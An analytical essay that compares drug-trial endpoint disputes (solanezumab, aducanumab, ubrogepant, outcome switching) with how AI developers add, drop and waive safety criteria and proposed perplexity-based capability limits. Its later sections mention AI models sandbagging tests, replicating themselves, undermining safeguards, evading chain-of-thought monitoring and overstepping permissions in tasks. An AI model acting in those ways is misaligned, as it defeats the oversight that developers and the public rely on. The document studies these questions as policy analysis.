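In its 2018 draft, the FDA also changed its reasoning, rejecting the view that an effect on cognition means nothing without a separate effect on function. It argued that the problem was with the tests, since remembering a few more words from a list may not matter to anyone, but a large improvement across many mental abilities clearly would. The agency was therefore willing to consider approval, perhaps full approval, for a drug with a persuasive effect on several cognitive tests in patients who had no functional problems yet. If patients already had mild functional problems, the company still had to show that the drug helped with those.

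The 2024 draft extends the cognition-only option to patients whose functional problems are just beginning. For these patients, the FDA would generally also expect that biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the underlying disease, improve and that function shows a favourable trend. For patients with clear cognitive and functional problems, the agency still wants an effect on both. It lists the document as a draft, so the policy is not settled.

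Researchers disagreed about how much had changed. Suzanne Hendrix of Pentara, the consultancy whose staff later argued for averaging endpoints, called the FDA's 2018 draft guidance "great news" in Alzforum's *FDA OKs Cognition as Sole Outcome Measure for Preclinical AD Trials*. Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, thought it neither raised nor lowered the barriers to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance for Alzheimer's Trials*.

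ResearchersAgainstAlzheimer's (2018) wanted the FDA to go much further. *ResearchersAgainstAlzheimers Endpoints Analysis* asked for accelerated approval based on either cognition or function, for everyone from people with mild cognitive impairment to those with moderate dementia. A useless drug would have almost twice the chance of passing if companies could pick the endpoint after seeing the results. Making them pick it beforehand would prevent that increase, but a drug that improved only cognitive test scores could still reach the market.

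### Solanezumab

Eli Lilly's antibody solanezumab binds to the dissolved form of amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company first ran two large trials, EXPEDITION and EXPEDITION2, with cognition and function as co-primary endpoints. EXPEDITION failed. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* reports that the company had those results before EXPEDITION2 ended, and changed that trial's primary endpoint to cognition alone, in patients with mild disease only. EXPEDITION2 also failed.

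When researchers pooled the patients with mild disease from both trials, however, those on solanezumab had declined about 34% less in cognition and 18% less in function than those on placebo. Some people urged the FDA to approve the drug on this evidence, but the agency insisted on another trial.

Lilly began that trial, EXPEDITION3, in 2013 and enrolled 2,129 patients with mild dementia. It again made cognition and function co-primary endpoints. On 15 March 2016, after enrolment had finished, it made function a secondary endpoint (*Lilly Announces Change to Primary Endpoint of EXPEDITION3 Study*, 2016). Lilly reasoned that cognitive decline precedes and predicts functional decline. On that view, a benefit to cognition predicts a later benefit to function, which an 18-month trial might end too early to show.

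Lilly's argument for changing the endpoint in its solanezumab trial was plausible, but also convenient, because the earlier results had been weaker on function. Lilly acknowledged that regulators would still consider both endpoints necessary. Its shares fell 3.5% that day, according to The Pharma Letter's *Eli Lilly alters solanezumab trial endpoint* (2016).

In November 2016 the company reported that the trial had failed. The table gives the differences after 80 weeks, with positive numbers favouring solanezumab.

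| Scale and its range | What it measures | Role in the trial | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS-Cog14, 0–90 | Cognition | Only primary endpoint | 0.80 (−0.14 to 1.73) |
| ADCS-iADL, 0–56 | Function | Co-primary until March 2016 | 1.00 (0.17 to 1.83) |
| MMSE, 0–30 | Cognition | Secondary | 0.49 (0.10 to 0.88) |
| FAQ, 0–30 | Function | Secondary | 0.40 (−0.13 to 0.93) |
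| CDR-SB, 0–18 | Both | Secondary | 0.34 (0.11 to 0.57) |
| iADRS, 0–146 | Both | Secondary | 1.68 (0.29 to 3.06) |

Solanezumab missed on cognition, so it would have failed even if Lilly had kept the original rule requiring success on both cognition and function. But the drug did better on function, which Lilly had demoted, than on cognition. The confidence interval for function corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so solanezumab would have passed if the plan had allowed success on either endpoint, with a Bonferroni correction for the two tests.

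Choosing among the scales afterwards would have made success even easier. BioSpace's *As Biogen's Drug Shines, Eli Lilly Releases Detailed Results* gives a p-value of 0.004 for the CDR-SB, a scale the FDA had named as suitable for slightly earlier patients. Lilly's plan ruled out choosing afterwards by putting the endpoints in a fixed order and stopping formal testing at the first failure, which was the primary endpoint.

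Paul Aisen, who helped run the solanezumab trial, accepted that it had to count as a failure, but The Hospitalist's *EXPEDITION 3* reports that he called it "a negative study that confirms a beneficial treatment". All six scales favoured the drug, but they were measured in the same patients, so if the solanezumab group happened to contain people who decline more slowly, every scale would favour the drug.

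The differences were also tiny. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that Schneider doubted even a 1.5-point difference on the main cognitive scale would matter to patients, and that he praised the FDA for resisting calls for early approval. The later A4 trial tested solanezumab for about four and a half years in people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and found no slowing of decline. *The Efficacy of Solanezumab in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 meta-analysis of four trials, found no significant effect on cognition, though its estimate is less precise than EXPEDITION3's alone.

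Lilly changed its endpoint at an acceptable time, before it had seen which patients in EXPEDITION3 were doing better. It could draw on the earlier trials, but learning from them is a legitimate reason to change an endpoint. The company also found a proper use for the scales that had looked better. As *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and function* describes, Lilly made the iADRS, which combines cognition and function, the primary endpoint of its trials of another antibody, donanemab. The larger of those trials succeeded, and the FDA approved donanemab in 2024.

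### Aducanumab and the amyloid surrogate

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner or is easier to measure. A surrogate is good only if treatments that improve it also improve the outcome, so it isn't enough for the surrogate to predict the outcome.

The standard warning about surrogate endpoints, which stand in for outcomes such as death, comes from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. But surrogates can also save lives, because waiting for deaths in every trial can keep effective drugs from people who have little time left. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created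 accelerated approval, which allows approval based on surrogates, and the amount of HIV in a patient's blood proved a good guide to whether a drug was working.

Biogen's antibody aducanumab removes amyloid plaques from the brain. The company tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. That October it announced that it would seek approval after all, based on a new analysis (Craven, 2021, *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease*).

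With the extra data, the two trials had different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on the CDR-SB than those on placebo, a reduction of 22% with a p-value of 0.012. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo. Biogen attributed the difference to a protocol change partway through, which had allowed more patients in EMERGE to get the full high dose for long enough. That may be right, but the company proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

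The FDA usually wants two successful trials, which is an all-must-pass rule applied to trials instead of endpoints. If one success out of two is enough, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 0.06% to almost 5%, just as it does with two independent endpoints. Averaging the two trials' results gives about 0.18 points less decline on the drug, with a p-value of roughly 0.09.

The FDA's statistical review of aducanumab was critical and its neurological review was glowing, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. On 6 November 2020, the agency asked its outside advisers to vote on four questions. The table combines the vote counts from Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer's disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

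| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

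The wording of the first question was disputed because it told the advisers to set aside the trial that had failed. A regulator's framing of a question can influence the verdict almost as much as its choice of endpoint. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that several advisers came to feel that the FDA, as well as Biogen, was promoting the favourable trial. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) describes them as accusing the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses.

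Patients argued for approval at the same meeting. Being Patient's *Aducanumab Setback* reports that one told the advisers his family could live with the damage already done to his brain as long as he lived longer. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Approved to Treat Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the advocacy group UsAgainstAlzheimer's urged its members to write to the FDA in support, while many researchers called for another trial. A new trial would have taken years, and in that time someone in the early stages of dementia can go from being eligible for a drug to being too ill to benefit from it.

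On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval based on the fall in amyloid, which it judged reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and required Biogen to run a further trial. The advisers had never voted on whether less amyloid meant slower decline, and FDA officials had told them at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. In its 2018 draft, the agency had found no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such biomarkers would predict a benefit.

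The FDA adopted the surrogate for this drug after seeing the drug fall short on the planned endpoint. ENGAGE was also evidence against the surrogate, because the high dose cut amyloid by 59% but patients did no better than on placebo. Brain scans also showed swelling or small bleeds in about 41% of patients on the high dose, compared with 10% on placebo, though most had no symptoms from them.

One adviser resigned and called the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Patrizia Cavazzoni, the FDA's head of drug evaluation, strongly rejected that description, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. She defended accelerated approval as a way to give patients with serious diseases earlier access to potentially valuable drugs. Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021), in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, stress that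 aducanumab was the first new drug for the disease in two decades.

The case for early access depended on the follow-up trial, which never reached a result, so no one is now likely to find out whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was closer to the truth. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved trials, and few people took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the follow-up trial, saying it was shifting resources to other drugs.

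Later evidence has supported the surrogate, amyloid removal, more than it has supported aducanumab. In a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaques, patients declined 27% less on the CDR-SB over 18 months than those on placebo, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Donanemab also clears plaques. These results make it more plausible that removing amyloid helps somewhat, but they came after the decision on aducanumab and don't show that aducanumab works. In its 2024 draft, the FDA warns that a surrogate suitable for one product should not be assumed to suit another.

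AI developers also use surrogate endpoints. They use a model's score on biology questions to estimate how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Two trials, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Hong and colleagues, show how much the score and the actual help can differ.

### The migraine patient's own choice

The dispute over migraine drugs was mainly about whether the endpoints were equally important. Offen and colleagues wanted pain to be the only primary endpoint. They argued that the four older endpoints (pain, nausea, and sensitivity to light and to sound) failed their swap test. They cited patients' rankings and the International Headache Society's recommendation that freedom from pain at two hours should usually be the primary measure.

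The FDA chose a different solution, which it proposed in 2014 and finalized in 2018. It kept a second endpoint, freedom from the most bothersome symptom other than pain, and let each patient name that symptom. Pain is the most prominent feature of an attack, but the FDA notes that people differ in which of the other three symptoms matters most.

Letting patients choose their most bothersome symptom also removes a statistical problem. Many attacks come without nausea, and a drug can't relieve a symptom the patient doesn't have. Suppose 60% of patients start with nausea, and the drug clears it in half of them while placebo clears it in 35%. Among all patients, 70% on the drug and 61% on placebo are then free of nausea, a difference of 9 points. Every patient has their chosen symptom at the start, so with the same drug the difference on that measure would be the full 15 points. At 80% power,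 the trial would need about 170 patients per group instead of about 430.

Lipton and colleagues (2019) applied the newer rule in *Effect of Ubrogepant vs Placebo on Pain and the Most Bothersome Associated Symptom in the Acute Treatment of Migraine*, which compared two doses of the drug with placebo in 1,355 patients.

| After two hours | Placebo | 25 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of pain | 14.3% | 20.7% | 21.8% |
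| Free of most bothersome symptom | 27.4% | 34.1% | 38.9% |

The 50 mg dose succeeded on both endpoints. The 25 mg dose succeeded on pain (p = 0.03) but narrowly missed on the other symptom (p = 0.07). These p-values are corrected for multiple tests. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the 25 mg dose's effect on the symptom excluded zero, running from 0.6 to 12.7 percentage points. The company needed the correction because it could have succeeded with either dose, though each dose had to pass on both endpoints. In December 2019 the FDA approved ubrogepant at 50 and 100 mg.

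A drawback of the newer rule is that a drug could pass by relieving sensitivity to light, the symptom patients name most often, without doing anything for nausea. Ubrogepant's official label lists reduced sensitivity to light and sound among the drug's effects, but not reduced nausea, so the drug might well have failed the older rule. Researchers still report each symptom separately, so a doctor can choose another drug for a patient who mainly suffers from nausea.

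This was the least bitter of the disputes, partly because the FDA set the rule for every company before the new trials began. Patients name their symptom before they take the drug. If they named it afterwards, some would probably pick a symptom because it had or hadn't improved, and the result would mean little.

### Endpoints that change between registration and publication

The FDA can hold a company to the endpoints in its trial plan. Medical journals have less power over their authors and are often less interested in the plan. Researchers register a trial publicly before it starts and list the outcomes they will measure. Outcome switching, or endpoint switching, means publishing a different set of outcomes without saying so.

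Study 329 was a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The drug did not significantly outperform placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original protocol. The researchers tested at least 19 other outcomes, found a benefit on four, and reported in 2001 that the drug was effective. An independent reanalysis in 2015 found that it was neither effective nor safe in teenagers.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford set up the COMPare project to find out how common switching was. They examined every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks from October 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those listed in the protocol or registry entry before the trial began, and wrote to the journal whenever they found an undeclared difference. They published the results in 2019 in *COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring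 58 misreported trials in real time*.

Of 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added more than five undeclared new outcomes per trial. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
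|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

The editors of *Annals* published the letters but told readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate guide to a trial's quality. They argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one. Some of the trials' authors replied that they had settled their outcomes after the trial started but before anyone analysed the data. Others thought readers should trust researchers to report honestly.

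The editors had a point about the records. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial, so COMPare had to rely on the registry for the rest. It also counted a missing minor outcome much like a missing major one, and did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better. Mathieu and colleagues had examined this in an earlier study, *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009). They found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials had changed a primary outcome. They could judge the effect in 23 of these, and in 19 the change favoured a statistically significant result. The sample is small, but changes made for honest reasons would be unlikely to favour significant results so often.

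Researchers who changed their outcomes before analysis had the same reasonable defence as Lilly in 2016. But Lilly announced its change, so anyone could check the timing and look up the result for function. When a paper doesn't mention the change, readers can't tell a careful improvement from a search for a better p-value. Researchers could still replace a bad outcome, but COMPare asked them to report the original one as well and explain the change, which takes a few lines in a paper.

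Holding researchers to their planned endpoints is harder to justify when they discover a better measure only after seeing the results. They can report it as a finding to test again, but a new drug trial may take years, and patients who might benefit from the drug have to wait for it. An AI developer has less need of an exception, because it can add the better measure to the plan for its next model, which is often only months away.

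## How AI safety criteria are added, dropped and waived

An AI developer can usually drop a safety criterion by publishing a new version of its framework, whereas a drug company that wants to drop a difficult endpoint has to persuade a regulator. Since 2025, developers have added some dangers to their lists, removed others, loosened the rules that combine them, and specified when they may release a model that fails a criterion.

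### Which dangers get onto the list

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it adopted five tests for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the change, names them, and the framework defines them roughly as follows:

- plausible: someone can trace a path from the model's ability to the harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the ability to cause the harm;
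- severe: the harm is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: people could not cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a workable way to undo it.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it has all five properties. This makes a model easier to release, because fewer dangers can block it, whereas requiring the model itself to pass every test makes release harder. If OpenAI recognised each property nine times out of ten when it was present, and its mistakes were independent, it would track only 59% of the dangers that belong on its list (0.9⁵).

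The requirement that a danger be measurable is the most doubtful of the five. A company can't set a useful pass mark for a danger it has no way to test, but a danger without a good test can be just as serious. OpenAI puts such dangers in a separate group, called "research categories", while it works out how the harm would happen and how to test for it. In 2025 these were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself and keeping itself running), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The release rule doesn't cover them. Leaving out sandbagging is a problem because it would spoil the test results for all three of the dangers that OpenAI does track.

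OpenAI also took persuasion off the list. Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could not release a model that it rated above "medium" on persuasion after safeguards. Since 2025 it has dealt with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which of the tests persuasion failed. It was most likely the last one, which requires the harm to be immediate or irremediable, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it.

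This approach has some merit because the harm from persuasion builds up over many conversations, so a company that monitors how people use its model has a chance to notice it, which it would not have with a released virus. But investigators find misuse only after it has begun, limits on campaigning apply only to people who use OpenAI's own service, and neither measure can stop a model from being released.

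By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change. It said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The decision may also have been influenced by the European Code of Practice, published that July, which requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

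The objection to Google's addition of manipulation is that nobody knows how to measure the danger well. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking uses many of the same skills as a manipulator, and an experiment that shifts opinions for an afternoon is weak evidence that a model could sway an election. Google counts only severe harm in high-stakes settings, which narrows what has to be measured but doesn't provide a way to measure it. With tests this weak, the new criterion will make a difference only if Google presumes that a model is dangerous until it has evidence otherwise.

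### What developers test without requiring

Developers measure many properties that cannot stop a release on their own. Honesty is a release criterion at xAI, and Meta gives it as an example of what it might require, but the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no threshold for honesty itself. Under these three frameworks, a high rate of lying would matter mainly as evidence about something else, such as whether a model's reports about its own work can be believed.

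Alignment, meaning how far a model's inclinations match what its developer intended, counts toward release only under certain conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment testing and close monitoring under internal deployment, and protection against misalignment on a large scale under external deployment. A step like these is a criterion only if a particular result would stop the release. At Google and Anthropic, the relevant thresholds concern what a model could do if it were misaligned, given its stealth or its access to high-stakes settings, so a weak model with bad inclinations would pass. Releasing the weak model is defensible because it can do little damage, but its developer may use the same methods to build a stronger one.

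The readability of a model's reasoning has an even less certain place in these frameworks. Current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and developers monitor these steps for signs of bad intentions. If the steps stopped reflecting what the model was doing, the loss would not directly trigger any of the frameworks' thresholds. The developer would have to notice that this safeguard had stopped working and reassess whether the rest were adequate.

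Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that today's main methods of auditing alignment will degrade further and that models will become more aware of when someone is testing or training them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants the ability to monitor models to become a condition for building stronger ones.

### One limit instead of a list

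In November 2026, Pachocki published a proposal that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

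On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

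A general limit addresses the main weakness of a list of criteria, which is that a danger nobody thought of can't block a release. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from models getting better at compressing text, so a measure of compression should give some warning of them even if nobody knows what they will be.

Perplexity is such a measure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

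log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model would score 0 if it always gave the correct token a 100% chance, and 0.69 if it always gave it a 50% chance. Developers also call this score the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models score between 0.68 and 0.70.

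A developer could pass through that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on unseen text from the company's own code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate but only about seven weeks at the later one, leaving rival companies little time to agree on a milestone and meet it. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about it and notes that OpenAI admits the set of unseen text is small.

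### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

His first objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the scale of general ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-5.2 is hardly better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older.

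Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure with almost no downside, by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case: a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also be enough. If a developer altered a model so that, at one token in a hundred, it gave the correct token a hundredth of its former probability, log-perplexity would rise by ln(100)/100, or 0.046, which is more than twice the width of Pachocki's range.

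A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, the model that divides it into 100 tokens scores 0.70 and the model that divides it into 130 scores 0.54. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral party could fairly easily assemble a common set of texts.

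Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but Pachocki had already listed the neglect of later training among his proposal's difficulties, so they disagree less about the facts than about how much importance to give loss. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. That again makes several criteria, so someone has to decide whether a developer must stay within the limit on each one or only within a limit on some weighted total.

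Larsen and colleagues argue that while a limit holds, researchers keep finding more efficient training methods but do not use them. If those methods leaked, or the limit were lifted, a company could catch up very quickly. Better measurement would not solve this problem. They still think a limit would do more good than harm, because the delay gives people time to prepare, and they favour one if a reasonable third party adjudicates.

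Altman and Brockman did not name a third party. Constantin notes that they gave no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the current proposal, since a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. Perplexity would work better as a warning than as a pass mark. A sharp fall could require a developer to run fuller tests before continuing, much as Meta uses simple hacking challenges to decide which models must take harder ones. A good score would never count in a model's favour.

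### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its decision rule rather than its measure of risk. It dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable and began weighing that risk against the models' benefits.

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing its hopes for the old policy. It says the policy forced it to build better safeguards, particularly classifiers against biological misuse, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. That didn't happen, and Anthropic groups the reasons into three categories.

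Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had done little about AI safety. No company could provide the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights against the most capable states. RAND describes that level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies.

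Anthropic could have kept its old rule by writing easy-to-meet definitions of the safeguards it had not yet specified, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Supporters of the rewritten policy can fairly argue that a company is more useful to the public if it publishes how far its practices fall short of what it thinks necessary than if it meets a standard it has weakened.

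The first objection to withdrawing the commitment is the timing. A commitment to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment as that point came closer. Anthropic's argument from ambiguity is also weak by its own earlier standard, which required a positive case for safety, so a developer unable to tell whether the risk was low should have held back or added safeguards. The new goals for safety work, set out in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Comparing benefits and risks may also lead a developer to approve a long series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

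The argument about security against states is stronger, because a company can't do what is technically infeasible, however determined it is. It could still decline to build the model that needs such protection, but whether that would help depends on what other developers do.

### The collective-action argument in numbers

Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.8%. If one developer stops and the risk from each of the others stays the same, the chance falls to 5.9%. Stopping increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the remaining three above about 2.7%, an increase of a third. That might happen if they relied heavily on the fourth developer's safety research, or if revenue from its former customers let them move faster.

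The result changes for a developer that is much more careful than its rivals. If its own risk is 0.5% and each rival's is 2%, the total is 6.4%. Stopping removes so little risk that it backfires if the rivals' risk goes up by only 8%, to about 2.2% each. The argument is therefore stronger for more careful developers, but every developer that believes itself more careful than the rest can use it, including those that are wrong about this.

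These numbers also leave out the possibility that one company's pause would persuade other companies to pause or a government to act. Anthropic's old policy relied on that hope. In the new policy, the commitments Anthropic makes unilaterally largely do not, though the company still publishes recommendations for everyone.

### Later amendments

Anthropic has amended the new policy several times and keeps a public log with marked-up copies. In April 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. It said this didn't significantly change the policy. But the clarified threshold is harder to reach than a doubling in productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast won't double the rate of progress if they are waiting for computing power. The same version made it clearer that Anthropic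 may pause whenever it sees fit.

The amendment from the end of April lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the trust regularly. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind, and changed how it reports on the risks of individual models between Risk Reports.

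### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI has not replaced its rule, but it has a clause for relaxing it. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
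- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The third condition is hard to meet. Suppose a rival's model blocks half of all attempts at some kind of misuse, OpenAI's equally capable model blocks 99%, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. An attacker who tries both models succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI lowers its own protection to 60%, which is still better than its rival's, the attacker succeeds 70% of the time. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds little risk only if the rival's model is at least as capable and blocks almost nothing.

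The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but not by much if several companies adopt the same clause. Each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer and still truthfully report that it was more protective than the company that prompted the change.

Anthropic holds itself to the stricter standard it recommends to the industry mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have comparable protections, so anyone who wants to insist on that standard has to show that the competition permits it. OpenAI instead requires anyone who wants to relax its safeguards to show that the competition justifies doing so. When nobody is sure who is ahead, OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay in place, while Anthropic's stricter standard doesn't apply.

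xAI's waiver doesn't depend on competitors. Its August 2025 framework allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risk indicated by a particular benchmark. The example is a model that is dangerous for cyberattacks but helps defenders more than attackers. With this clause, xAI's two numerical limits, which looked like the strictest all-must-pass rule in the industry, become a trade-off rule whenever the company decides to use it. The example is a good one, because the ability to find a software flaw serves both sides. The case for excusing a failure on biological weapons would be far weaker, since few people need answers to restricted questions in order to defend themselves, but the clause is not confined to cyber.

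### Who decides and who can object

Management makes the final decision at all three companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leaders don't have to follow its advice, but the board can reverse their decision. xAI weighs the benefits itself, and its waiver, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't require a public announcement.

An internal adviser's influence depends on staff who can produce the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may also change the clause on competitors and the arrangements for applying it.

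Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance, updated in early 2026, forbids retaliation, gives staff several channels for reporting a violation, and lets them ask informally whether something might be one. But a discretionary decision is hard to report as a violation. If the safety policy requires only a judgment about whether benefits justify risks, an employee who thinks they don't disagrees with the chief executive but has no breach to report.

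California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. This duty doesn't appear to apply when a developer uses a waiver already written into its framework, because the framework hasn't changed. The law may therefore make it easier to use a broad waiver than to amend a narrow rule.

### Strict rules with waivers

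One argument for Anthropic's approach is that a strict rule the developer will waive is worse than a looser one it will keep. For example, in the earlier test for unauthorised action, an unfit model oversteps its permissions in 1% of tasks and a good one in 0.1%. The looser rule requires the model to complete 300 tasks without overstepping, and the stricter rule requires 460.

| Rule | Unfit model released | Good model released |
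|---|---|---|
| 300 clean tasks, no waivers | 4.9% | 74% |
| 460 clean tasks, no waivers | 1.0% | 63% |
| 460 clean tasks, waivers for a random 10% of failures | 10.9% | 67% |
| 460 clean tasks, waivers for 40% of good models that fail and 2% of unfit ones | 3.0% | 78% |

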